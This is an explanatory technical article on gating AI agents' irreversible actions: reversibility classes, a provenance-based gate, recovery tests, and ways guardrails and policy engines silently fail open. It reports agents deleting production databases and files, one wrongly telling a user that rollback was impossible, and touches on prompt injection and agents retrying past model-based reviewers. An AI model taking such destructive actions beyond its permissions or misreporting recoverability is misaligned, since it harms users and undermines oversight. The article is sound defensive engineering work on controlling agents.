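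Rewinding an agent in L3M restores only the files that L3M recorded. Eisenach and colleagues add that if a crash occurs after a call takes effect in an outside service but before L3M records the result, L3M may have no record of whether the call succeeded, so someone has to check with the service.

### Two databases deleted by coding agents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

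Replit's AI agent was working in development and should not have been able to reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it did and promised to separate development and production databases, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, including database changes. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice, ran the rollback and got his data back. An agent's statement about whether something is recoverable is model output, so a gate should not use it to set a reversibility class. The documented rollback also discards every change made after the checkpoint, so it can erase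 later work, as restoring a whole file can.

The second deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a task in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume on Railway. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may not be the real reason it deleted the volume, but the volume did hold the live database.

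Crane had also misjudged an access token, which the agent found in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirmed that the token covered the whole account and conceded that the company's process for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious. He wrote that the narrower tokens limit which projects a program can reach, so a token for the live project might still have allowed this deletion.

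Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, erased them immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer had lost through the API on 13 April. The same deletion therefore belonged in different reversibility classes depending on whether it was made through the dashboard or the API.

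Crane believed the backups were gone too, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes them. He restored a three-month-old copy. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also kept copies off site. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that the data had been recovered "apparently in full". Abdelwahab did not specify which copy Railway used.

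The deletion was still at best R3, since only Railway's staff could reverse it and they took about three days. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. A copy of Friday's database would also lack any bookings entered over the weekend, so somebody would have had to merge them in. Railway has since applied its existing 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

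### A recovery test that also protects later work

The following test checks for both failures, a mistake that survives the recovery and later work that doesn't.

1. Write down everything the recovery must bring back, including row counters, access rights and notes that other programs rely on. Name the login and the route that the workflow will use. If the action sends anything outside the system, no restore can cover that part.

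2. Make two identical test copies of the system. On the first, take the capture, run the action with a deliberate mistake, and then make a legitimate change such as adding a new invoice. On the second, make only the legitimate change. The second copy is now b(s), the right answer.

3. Run the recovery on the first copy with the workflow's own login, then compare the two copies. Don't compare the result with the starting state, because a recovery that erased the new invoice would pass.

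4. Repeat the test with no later change, with a change to the same field, and with a change that depends on the mistake, such as a row added to a table that the agent should never have created. In the last two cases the recovery should stop, keep the later change and alert someone. If such overlaps are common in real use, classify the action as R3, because a person will often have to finish the recovery.

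5. Make the capture fail, then make it produce an empty file. The action should return to its harsher class both times.

6. Try the recovery near the end of the retention period. For a compensating step, compare the real cost with the recorded limit, and run the step twice to make sure that it doesn't issue two refunds.

7. Lower the class only for the version, arguments and route that passed, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

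## Blocking the actions that depend on an unverified component

The earlier procedures give a team a provenance label for every component, a reversibility class for every action, and test results for the recoveries it relies on. These records can prevent a wrong payment only if the gate reads them just before each action runs and holds back any action that depends on something nobody has checked.

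### The gate's algorithm

1. Freeze the call. Copy the tool's name, its version and every argument, and base the whole decision on that copy. Otherwise an agent could change the account number after the gate had approved the payment.

2. Find the record of the tool and of every component that supplied an argument. Recompute each hash, and treat a record that no longer matches as missing.

3. Fill each gap with the worst value, which is "unknown" for provenance and "irreversible" for the class.

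4. Work backwards through the dependency graph, which links each step to the steps it relies on, and take the worst label found there or on the tool itself. Include whatever decided that this step should run.

5. Check every earlier action that this one assumes has succeeded. If one of them failed, or nobody knows how it ended, hold the call whatever its label.

6. Look up the label and the class in the decision table.

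7. Allow the call, ask a person or block it, and save the decision before anything runs. If a label, a rule or an input has changed since step 1, start again.

If the lookup itself crashes, the action does what its owner chose in advance.

| Worst label behind the action | No effect | Restorable | Compensable | Hard to recover or irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow if tests put the failure rate below the threshold, otherwise ask |
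| Human input | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| Model output | Allow | Allow and notify | Allow within a set budget, otherwise ask | Ask |
| Unknown | Allow | Ask | Block | Block |

The table follows from the expected-cost rule. The possible loss grows from left to right, and the evidence about the failure rate gets weaker from top to bottom. A tool that nobody has examined always belongs in the bottom right cell because both of its labels are missing. The "allow" in the bottom row is for a known, harmless tool that receives unknown data, such as a function that counts the words in a stranger's email, and the tool's output stays unknown.

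One cell is less strict than the policy Waghmare and Sufi suggest, which requires a person to authorise every irreversible action. That policy would overload the approver in a company that sends hundreds of payments a day through well-tested code.

The system asks for approval when a person can check the action themselves, and blocks the action when they can't. A person can compare an order number with a ticket in a few seconds, but they can't tell from a converted price whether the plugin that converted it also copied the customer's details, so their approval would be a guess. A block therefore lasts until someone verifies the component or records an override.

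### Why the gate sits where the effect happens

Checking a plugin only once, at installation, can fail to establish that it is safe. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a plugin that sends email. Its code always calls the same send function, and written instructions tell a language model what to put in the message. One version of the instructions uses a fixed template, and another tells the model to copy a password into the message. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code cannot tell the two versions apart. *PACE* proves that if such a reviewer must never clear the leaking version, they cannot clear the harmless one either.

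The proof applies only when the evidence does not distinguish the two versions, and here a person who read the instructions would see the difference. Just before the call, the gate has access to the message itself, what the agent has already read and what the user asked for. PACE is a gate that runs at that point. It refuses any call whose tool or arguments have no declared description, and it cancels an approved call if the records the approval was based on have since changed.

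The effect must also be possible only through the gate. The surest way to ensure this is to keep the payment credentials in the gate and never give them to the agent. Even then, the gate can't detect what a tool does internally. Li and colleagues list this among PACE's gaps, along with file changes that other programs make without going through the gate.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) recommends treating a model's output only as a proposal and having deterministic code decide what happens to it. That code should refuse when its rules conflict. The paper reports no test results for this design, but there are good reasons for it. A team can test a deterministic gate and rerun its past decisions to find out what went wrong. An agent also can't get a refused call through such a gate by repeating it. If a model served as the gate and wrongly allowed a dangerous call 1%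 of the time, independently on each attempt, an agent that tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through.

### A refund that needs an unregistered plugin

A customer phones a shop to return a kettle, and a clerk types up the call as a ticket. The shop charged the customer in euros but sends refunds from a dollar account, so someone has added a currency plugin to the workflow without registering it.

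| Step | Class | Worst label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clerk's ticket | No effect | Human input | Allow |
| A model extracts the order number | No effect | Model output | Allow |
| Look up the order in the database | No effect | Model output | Allow |
| Convert the price with the plugin | Irreversible, because it has no record | Unknown | Block |
| Add an internal note to the order | Restorable | Model output | Allow and notify |
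| Pay the refund | Irreversible | Unknown | Block |

The database is accurate, but the lookup counts as model output because the model chose which order to look up. The seemingly harmless price conversion has to wait because nobody has established that the plugin does nothing else. The payment also has to wait because it needs the plugin's result.

The workflow can write the note "Refund requested for order 48213, waiting for currency conversion" without confirmation, because the note uses nothing from the plugin and replaces text that the workflow has already captured. If the note quoted the converted price, the gate would have to request confirmation first.

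A developer then reads the plugin's code. She finds that it multiplies the price by a rate the finance team uploads each morning and never connects to the network. She compares its results with known conversions, including some in yen, which has no smaller unit in everyday use. She labels this version as fixed code with no effect based on that evidence, and the conversion runs.

The payment still can't run unattended, because the plugin converted the price of whichever order the model picked, so the result counts as model output. The gate now requires a person's approval instead of blocking the payment. If the model had misread order 48213 as 48231, the database would have returned the correct price for someone else's order, the plugin would have converted it correctly, and the money would have gone to the wrong person.

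A person can catch this by reading the clerk's own words beside the order they should match. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, adds a similar confirmation to systems that answer questions from databases. His rule is that a component that can make things up may influence which action is proposed but never which one is executed. He led such a system at Apple from 2021 to 2024, but his account omits performance figures, so it supports the rule only with reasoning.

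Fixed code could do the same job by comparing the model's order number with facts that the model did not supply. Suppose the clerk had opened the ticket from the customer's account. A short function can confirm that the order belongs to that account, that its number appears in the ticket, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the payment goes back to the original card for no more than the original price. The worst remaining mistake is refunding the wrong order for that customer. If the shop can correct that on the next bill, the owner can reasonably let refunds that pass these checks go through without approval.

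If the customer had written the ticket, its text and the order number would both count as unknown. Even after the plugin was verified, the gate would keep blocking the payment until the function had checked the number. The function would also matter more, because the ticket could contain a prompt injection.

### When nobody knows whether a call worked

Suppose the gate allows the payment, and the connection to the bank drops before a reply arrives. The bank may or may not have paid, so the gate must block both a retry, which could pay the customer twice, and the email saying the refund is on its way, which could be false.

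Li and colleagues specify a log that keeps these cases apart. The right-hand column below applies the workflow rule to their statuses.

| Status | What it records | What dependent actions should do |
|---|---|---|
| PROPOSE | The exact call, before any decision | Wait |
| DECIDE | Whether the gate accepted or refused the call | Wait if it accepted, stop if it refused |
| DISPATCH | That the call is about to go out | Wait |
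| OUTCOME | A confirmed result | Continue if the result is the one they need |
| BLOCKED | Confirmation that the call never went out | Stop |
| CANCEL | That the gate dropped the call before sending it | Stop, unless a new attempt succeeds |
| UNKNOWN | That the call may have gone out, with no confirmed result | Wait |
| RECONCILE | An attempt to settle an unknown result | Wait for a confirmed result |

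This works because the gate saves a DISPATCH entry to disk before it sends anything. If the computer crashes and the log has no DISPATCH entry, the call was never sent, so the gate can safely cancel it. If there is a DISPATCH entry but no result, the gate marks the call UNKNOWN. Each new attempt gets its own number in the log but keeps the same reference number sent to the bank.

Li and colleagues did not build this part of PACE into the program they tested. They also note that it cannot guarantee an effect happens exactly once without support from the outside service.

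To settle an unclear payment, the workflow should first query the bank for a payment with that reference number. If there is one, the workflow records the result and releases the dependent actions. A "not found" response doesn't prove that the payment failed, because the request may still be in a queue, so the workflow should wait for the longest time the bank might take and then query again. If the payment still isn't found, the workflow can resend it with the same reference number. If the bank doesn't support such queries, somebody has to check the account.

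An idempotent call is usually safe to repeat immediately, unless someone else has changed the same thing since the first attempt. For example, if a call sets the delivery address to 12 Mill Lane and the customer then corrects the address, repeating the call overwrites the correction.

### Files moved into a folder that did not exist

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool, to move files into a new folder. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Gemini's command to create the folder failed, but Gemini did not detect the failure and moved the files anyway. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the database's own entry, and attempts to reverse the damage reportedly failed.

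This would happen if the folder didn't exist and each move renamed its file to the folder's name, overwriting the previous file. The entry uses words like "allegedly" because the story comes from Gupta, who posted what he described as the full record of the session. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* carries Ars Technica's report of the same events. Gemini's apology, which Slashdot also quotes, mentions the folder command, but an agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence.

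Creating an empty folder is almost harmless, so no reversibility class would have blocked it. The moves were dangerous because they all assumed that the folder existed. Step 5 of the algorithm would have held them until a line of fixed code had checked that the folder was on the disk. Setting the move command never to overwrite files would have limited the damage to one renamed file.

A similar problem appeared a year later. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while working in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Most often, the model had tried to point $HOME, the setting that gives the location of a user's files, at a temporary folder and had then deleted $HOME by mistake. Sottiaux added that this mainly happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review. Checking where $HOME pointed just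 before the deletion would have caught the mistake, whether the change of setting had failed or the model had failed to account for it.

### Refusing to build the workflow at all

TraceCompiler, which turns old agent logs into workflows, can block an action before there is a workflow to run. It did so in one of El Yadouni and Li's two case studies, which used the log that did not distinguish adding a song from removing one. The three agents in that log had each changed a Spotify playlist, and all three had read the instructions for both operations, so nothing else in the log showed which operation they had used.

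El Yadouni and Li call the playlist changes irreversible. A saved copy of the old playlist would probably make it possible to undo them, so a gate might have allowed them. But a workflow that can't distinguish adding from removing is useless even when every mistake can be repaired, and a refusal at this stage leaves no work partly finished.

Their other case study involved requesting money through the payment app Venmo. Two agents had found the person to ask in the user's Venmo friend list, and the third had used the phone's contacts. The researchers held out each run in turn, limited the workflow to the ways of finding people seen in the other two runs, and tested it on the held-out task. The workflow passed all seven checks on two of the tasks. On the third, it could not find the person, so it stopped without requesting money and passed one check of seven.

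The researchers counted that safe stop as a failure in the total of 15 out of 21, a mistake a team would also make if it judged its gate only by completed tasks. The score also depends on code that they wrote by hand for this one task. They had logs for 56 recurring tasks but did not report how many TraceCompiler would refuse to compile, so it is unclear whether it would refuse too many to be practical.

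### How well two gates performed

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a deterministic gate for business agents that can allow an action, refer it to a person or deny it. It follows six rules:

- An action that matches no rule goes to a person.
- A rule that forbids an action overrides every rule that allows it.
- Missing or rejected evidence never makes a decision more permissive.
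- Some high-impact actions need a person even when the evidence is complete.
- Each decision belongs to a particular version of the policy and a particular time.
- The log keeps enough for someone to repeat the decision later.

VeriWeave counts evidence by type, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change request. Even when an agent has the approved request, test results and a rollback plan for installing new software on a live system, VeriWeave still refers the installation to a person, because complete paperwork doesn't mean that anyone has accepted responsibility.

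The running service gave the expected decision in all 12 end-to-end tests. The researchers also tried VeriWeave on 60,000 synthetic cases, where it made the right decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have held. They then removed one control at a time.

| Control removed | Cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Required evidence | 28.7% |
| Forbidding rules override allowing rules | 21.2% |
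| Unmatched actions go to a person | 12.8% |
| Human review of high-impact actions | 8.9% |
| Policy version and time | 6.7% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.1% |

The correct answers in this benchmark come from the same kind of rules that VeriWeave enforces. The results are therefore good evidence that the program follows its rules, but they can't show that the rules suit a real company.

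A smaller but more informative test used 150 invented cases based on European and Austrian law. Two people judged the cases independently and agreed that 80 should be allowed, 20 reviewed and 50 denied. VeriWeave wrongly allowed none, but it sent 30 of the 80 allowable cases to a person. Two established policy engines, OPA and Cedar, made the same 30 mistakes when given equivalent rules, so the excess caution probably came from the rules.

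Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched the human judgements in 146 of the 150 cases, compared with VeriWeave's 120, and like VeriWeave it wrongly allowed none. This counts against any claim that a deterministic gate has better judgement. But a gate should have held only 70 of the cases, and by the rule of three, no failures in 70 cases means an upper bound of about 4% on either system's rate of wrongly allowed actions. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did not test Gemma on the synthetic cases, which included forged and contradictory evidence. A team could use a model like Gemma to find rules that are too strict, and leave the decision to the code.

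PACE's results show the drawback of blocking by provenance alone. PACE combines a check that blocks an unsafe action if untrusted or private data could have influenced it with a check that compares the action's effects with what the user's request authorised. The researchers tested each check separately on a subset of two agent benchmarks, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
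|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Provenance only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Authorisation only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Full PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The provenance check blocked every attack, but it also blocked nearly all ordinary work, because most of what an agent does depends on something it has read. Full PACE restores much of that work by releasing a blocked call when the user's request covers it. A workflow gate can do the same. If a signed-in user has requested a refund of order 48213 through a form, fixed code can check the payment against that request, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent has read.

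On the complete versions of eight benchmarks, full PACE reduced task completion by at most three percentage points, so the halving on AgentDyn may be partly due to how the researchers chose the subset. When they searched for new attacks on 30 targets, 21 succeeded without PACE and none succeeded with it, though the upper bound on the success rate with PACE is still about 11%. The mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version of PACE that never releases a blocked call, and the researchers did not test that version.

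### When the reviewer gives no answer

L3M, Amazon's system for running agents, uses a language model to review risky calls, but fixed code interprets the model's reply. The code takes the verdict from the first line that begins with "VERDICT:". Eisenach and colleagues proved that a reply without such a line counts as "wild", the riskiest tier. L3M also assigns this tier when it cannot reach the reviewer, and it ignores any tool calls the reviewer attempts.

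If the verdict is "wild", the agent can withdraw the call, find a safer way to do the work, or defend the call once more. If the two still disagree, a person decides. When nobody is there, as in an overnight run, L3M rejects the call unless someone set it in advance to approve such calls.

A workflow gate should block an action until its reviewers, including human ones, clearly approve it. An empty reply, a timeout or "looks fine, but check with Anna" should all leave the action blocked.

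The rule protects against missing answers but not wrong ones. If the reviewer mistakenly returns "safe" and the agent keeps the call, the call runs. Eisenach and colleagues accept this risk and rely on L3M's permission tokens to limit the damage. A gate without such limits should not release an irreversible action solely because a model returned "safe".

### Partial blocks, deadlocks and half-finished work

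Blocking only the actions that depend on an unverified component keeps the rest of the workflow useful, but the dependency graph has to include assumptions as well as data. For example, a confirmation email should depend on the refund step because the email is correct only if the refund went through. Whoever draws the graph should ask, for each step, what would make it wrong to run that step now.

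It may also be possible to remove the dependency. If the shop can refund the original card in euros, the refund doesn't need the currency plugin, so nobody has to verify the plugin.

A gate that blocks every workflow using an unverified plugin creates a deadlock, because it also blocks the test needed to verify the plugin. To avoid this, the gate can allow the test to run in a separate environment with no network access, real customer data or payment credentials, where the plugin can do no lasting harm.

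Approvals can also cause deadlocks, for example when the refund workflow locks an order while it waits for a manager whose screen can't open locked orders. A workflow should release its locks before it waits, then read the order again afterwards in case someone has changed it. The dependency graph should also include approvals and tests, so that a program can check it for loops before the workflow goes live. This check can miss dependencies left out of the graph, which is another reason to give every hold a deadline and a named owner.

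A queue can produce the same standstill without any loop. PACE proposes a protocol that accepts only one call at a time, which prevents calls from interfering with each other but lets a call that never finishes block the rest. A team that copies the protocol has to decide when to drop an unfinished call.

Blocking a workflow halfway through can do more harm than blocking it at the start. If a workflow cancels a customer's subscription and the gate then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the service nor the money. In a workflow with fixed steps, the gate can check the labels and classes of every component before the first lasting action, even though the values aren't known yet. If it would block a later step without which the earlier ones are pointless, the workflow should not start. If the steps can run in any order, those that need approval should come before those that can't be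 undone.

Some workflows will still stop in the middle. Sharma and Shah recommend that the system then cancel any requests under way, withdraw the agent's permissions, close its sessions and save a final record. If a request can't be cancelled, the record should include the compensating steps or a limited plan for repair. The gate may block those steps for the same reason it blocked the original action, so the team should verify them before the workflow first runs.

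When a stopped workflow resumes, the gate should run again from step 1. An approval to refund 92 dollars at Friday's exchange rate doesn't cover whatever the plugin returns on Monday.

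## Finding checks that fail without anyone noticing

A gate can stop working while the workflow around it continues. As Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, nobody has a reason to complain if the gate lets every payment through. Its log may also look the same as it would in a month when no call broke a rule.

A gate designed to fail closed can fail open because the workflow never calls it, the software ignores its error, its rule never matches, someone reversed its default, or nobody acts on its result. The manuals for widely used products describe examples of all five. Some are deliberate design choices, and they do the most harm to teams that don't know about them. The manuals explain what happens when a check fails, but not how often checks fail.

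### Calls that never reach the check

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, calls its checks guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, an input guardrail runs only if its agent is the first in the workflow, and an output guardrail runs only if its agent is the last. Suppose one agent reads invoices and hands them to another that pays them, and a developer attaches an input guardrail to the paying agent. The guardrail may be correct and pass its own tests, but it will never run.

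Developers can also attach guardrails to individual tools, but only to tools they have defined as functions. These guardrails don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the toolkit's built-in tools for editing files, operating a computer and running shell commands, even though the shell is one of the tools that most needs a check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. It also warns that applications built with the toolkit don't inherit Codex's automatic review, so developers who rely on it in Codex have to build their own for those applications.

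Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines, can send a change to an outside program, called an admission webhook, which approves or rejects it before it takes effect. The team that sets up the webhook lists the kinds of request that go to it, and all other requests bypass it. *Dynamic Admission Control*, from the Kubernetes 1.35 manual, describes how users can avoid the check if the list selects objects by labels that those users can set.

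The other problem arises because Kubernetes may offer the same kind of object through several versions of its interface. By default, a webhook registered for one version also receives equivalent requests made through another, but only until Kubernetes removes the registered version. Release 1.16 removed an old interface for deployments, which specify the programs to run, so a webhook registered only for that interface no longer receives requests for new deployments. A setting that blocks requests when the webhook fails doesn't help, because the webhook hasn't failed.

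### Errors that the software swallows

Software swallows an error when it catches the error and continues as if nothing had happened. OWASP, a non-profit that lists the most serious security risks in web applications, included a category for mishandled exceptional conditions in its 2025 list.

OpenAI also publishes a separate library, Guardrails, that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a guardrail fails to run, the library by default reports no violation and lets the request continue. The *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure. A typo in that name would disable the check on every request, and the application would appear to work normally.

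OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although it makes the check fail open. The alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error that the application can use to stop. A similar library from Mend also continues by default, but sets an `execution_failed` flag that the application can look for. OpenAI's guide to human review, by contrast, advises that agents doing cybersecurity work fail closed if the reviewer times out or becomes unavailable. A team therefore has to check what each setting does rather than rely on its name.

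Microsoft's documentation from November 2025 describes a similar default in its content filter for hosted language models. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns the status code 200, which means success. An error message appears in the part of the response that holds the filter's results, but an application that reads only the status code and the text will treat an unfiltered answer as a filtered one.

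In Kubernetes, every webhook has a failure policy that applies when the webhook returns an error or takes too long. "Fail", the default, rejects the request, while "Ignore" lets it through. The default time limit is 10 seconds. Kubernetes also counts the requests that webhooks reject, but a failed call adds to that count only under Fail, because under Ignore it doesn't cause a rejection. A webhook set to Ignore could therefore be down for a week without adding to the count, so the team needs another way to monitor it.

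### How an error in Cedar can cancel a prohibition

Cedar is a language and engine for deciding who may do what. A permit policy allows a request, a forbid policy overrides any permit, and Cedar denies any request that matches no policy. Cedar skips any policy that produces an error, even a forbid policy.

Suppose one policy permits an agent to pay invoices and another forbids paying any invoice whose "disputed" field is true. The result depends on that field as follows.

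| "Disputed" field | Permit policy | Forbid policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Applies | Does not apply | Allow |
| True | Applies | Applies | Deny |
| Missing | Applies | Error, so Cedar skips it | Allow |

An error in the permit policy would instead remove the agent's permission, so Cedar would deny the payment. Skipping a policy that errors therefore fails closed for permissions and open for prohibitions.

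Cedar's designers considered denying every request that caused an error in any policy. They decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 policies might start refusing every request when somebody added a faulty 101st. That is a good reason not to stop a whole application, but it doesn't make paying a disputed invoice safe.

An application can decide for itself how to handle policy errors, because Cedar's response lists the policies that produced them. One Cloud Please, an independent blog, suggests that developers consider overriding any "allow" that comes with an error. A narrower rule would block an irreversible action only if one of the failed policies was a prohibition, so a faulty permit policy elsewhere would not stop payments. The application has to add either rule itself, because skipping failed policies is the only error mode in version 4.11.0 of Cedar's source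 code.

Teams can also catch many of these errors before a policy goes live. Cedar's validator reports mistyped fields by comparing each policy with a schema, which lists the fields each kind of record should have. For fields that may legitimately be missing, One Cloud Please shows how to write a prohibition that applies unless the field exists and has the safe value. In the invoice example, the policy would forbid payment unless "disputed" exists and is false, so a missing field would block the payment.

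### Rules that never match

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is another engine for checking requests against rules, which developers write in a language called Rego. OPA's *Type checking your Rego policies with JSON schema in OPA* gives an example of a rule that should reject software from outside an approved source but misspells the field "kind" as "kinds". Rego treats a missing field as undefined, and a rule that depends on an undefined value produces no result. The test request contained two unapproved items, but OPA returned an empty list, just as it does when nothing is wrong. After the spelling was corrected, OPA reported both items.

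An undefined value can disable a rule in less obvious ways. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, even a "not equal" comparison with an undefined value is undefined. A rule that rejects a payment when the approver is not the manager therefore does nothing if the request doesn't include an approver.

A prohibition can also fail because of its own error message. In one of the manual's examples, a rule should reject a user whose location is not on an approved list. The message includes the username, so if the request has no username, OPA can't build the message and the rule returns nothing. The manual recommends writing messages with string interpolation, which puts a placeholder where the name should be. Errors in Rego's built-in functions also produce undefined results unless the calling program turns on a strict mode.

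Rules are safer when they grant specific permissions and refuse everything else. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* shows how the line `default allow := false` turns a missing field into a refusal. But the default doesn't protect a rule that allows something based on `not`, because in Rego `not` followed by an undefined value is true. A rule that allows payment if an invoice is "not disputed" will also allow payment of an invoice with no "disputed" field. The rule should require that the field exists and is false.

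OPA can catch the original typo if the team gives it a schema, reporting that "kinds" doesn't exist and listing the fields that do. This protection can also be missing without anyone noticing, because OPA ignores a policy's reference to a schema file unless someone runs OPA with the `--schema` option. A schema written inside the policy doesn't need that option.

Aqua Security's *Input Schema* describes the same problem in an older version of a security scanner, where a rule with a wrong field reports no issues even in files that violate it. Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language, handles the final result more cautiously. HashiCorp's *Language* says that a policy whose main rule is undefined counts as false, and that the calling program can find out that an undefined value was the cause. A gate should do the same, because an unexplained refusal is hard to fix.

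### Defaults that someone reversed

In the Model Context Protocol, a client should assume that a tool with no hints can change and destroy things. ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, assumes the reverse. *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* sets read-only to true and destructive to false by default, with a comment that most of the tools are read-only database queries.

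ToolUniverse uses a tool's own settings first, then those for its category, then those for its type, and finally the general default. The code makes two exceptions. It marks tools that combine other tools as neither read-only nor destructive, and tools that run Python code as destructive. Any other tool whose author forgot the hints is labelled harmless, even if it deletes files.

This default is convenient for a library of mostly queries, because otherwise users might have to confirm every lookup. But it defeats the protocol's protection, which applies only when a hint is missing. If the server passes the filled-in values to a client, nothing in them shows whether somebody checked the tool or the library filled in the value. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conversion, the filled-in values would move an unlabelled tool on a trusted server from R4, irreversible, to R0, no effect.

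The user might never see a confirmation request either. A March 2026 draft blog post from the Model Context Protocol reports that Copilot in VS Code runs read-only tools without asking. A team that tests its client with a harmless unlabelled tool should therefore also check which hints the client receives.

An add-on can also override the default of the platform it runs on. KEDA, which adjusts how many copies of a program Kubernetes runs, registers its webhooks with the Ignore policy, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* for version 2.13. This lets changes continue when KEDA's webhook is unavailable. Someone who has read only the Kubernetes manual would expect Fail, so it is better to check the setting on the running system.

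### Results that nobody acts on

A check can find a violation without stopping anything. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, the library runs its guardrails on every call but suppresses enforcement by default. It returns the violation as part of the result instead of raising an error, so the call goes ahead unless the application reads that result and stops. Setting `suppress_enforcement` to false makes the library raise an error.

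A check's result can also arrive too late to prevent an action. By default, input guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK run at the same time as the model, which reduces the delay for the user. If the guardrail takes two seconds to reject a request and the agent sends an email after one second, the rejection doesn't stop the email. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the guardrail's result.

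### How much of the time a check is broken

Functional safety, the engineering discipline that studies emergency equipment, has a simple formula for failures that nobody notices, and it also works for a gate. For example, a shut-off valve may stay open for years, so nobody learns that it has jammed until a test or an emergency.

Let r be the rate of undetected failures and T the time between tests. The probability that the check fails between two tests is about rT. A failure is about equally likely at any moment in that interval, so the check stays broken for T/2 on average before the next test finds the fault. The average share of time for which the check is down is therefore

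rT × (T/2) / T = rT/2.

Suppose a check fails unnoticed once every 1,000 days on average (r = 0.001 per day), and 200 irreversible calls pass through it each day.

| Time between tests | Share of time down | Unguarded calls a day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.05% | 0.1 |
| 7 days | 0.35% | 0.7 |
| 30 days | 1.5% | 3 |

Unguarded calls come in long runs, which the averages don't show. With monthly testing, the check works throughout about 97% of months. In the other 3%, it is down for about 15 days on average, and about 3,000 calls go through unguarded. Most of those calls may be fine, but if the check would have stopped one in a hundred, about 11 bad calls a year get through with monthly testing, compared with about one every three years with daily testing.

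The formula is accurate only when rT is small. For a constant failure rate, the exact share is 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT). With yearly tests, the formula gives 18%, close to the exact 16%. With a test every 2,000 days, it gives 100%, but the exact share is 57%.

The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault. Suppose a daily test misses a tenth of failures, and only a yearly audit finds those. The missed failures alone leave about 3.6 unguarded calls a day, more than a monthly test that finds every fault would leave. A broader test can therefore prevent more unguarded calls than a more frequent one.

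If each repair takes a day, repair time adds an average of 0.2 unguarded calls a day, twice as many as remain with daily testing. The team can avoid this by stopping irreversible calls until the check works again.

The constant failure rate is the least realistic assumption. Rules usually break when someone edits them, and a rule with a mistyped field has never worked. Teams therefore need to test rules before release and after every change. A policy service that times out under heavy load also fails when the most calls arrive.

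Few teams know r for their own gate, but the rule of three gives a cautious figure. After 300 daily tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on r is 0.01 a day, ten times the rate in the example. At that rate, monthly testing would leave about 27 calls a day unguarded.

### Breaking the gate on purpose

Alerts and backup checks need testing as well as the gate. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, lists findings from a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems could hide that other automated systems were misconfigured, and automatic protections against failure could themselves fail and mislead the crew. Eighteen selected cases can't show how often this happens, but the same could happen in a workflow. If a gate uses stored labels whenever the label database is down, the outage could last for weeks before anyone notices. The gate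 should send an alert whenever it falls back on stored labels.

The following test covers all five ways of failing open.

1. Build a test copy of the workflow in which the payment tool only writes each payment to a list. Confirm from inside the copy that it can't reach the bank, customers' data or the internet. People often assume such isolation without verifying it, and in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed misconfigured evaluations that had let its models reach real organisations.

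2. Send one payment that the gate should allow and one that it should refuse. Only the allowed payment should appear on the list. This catches a gate whose refusals nobody acts on, and also one that refuses everything, which would appear to pass the remaining steps.

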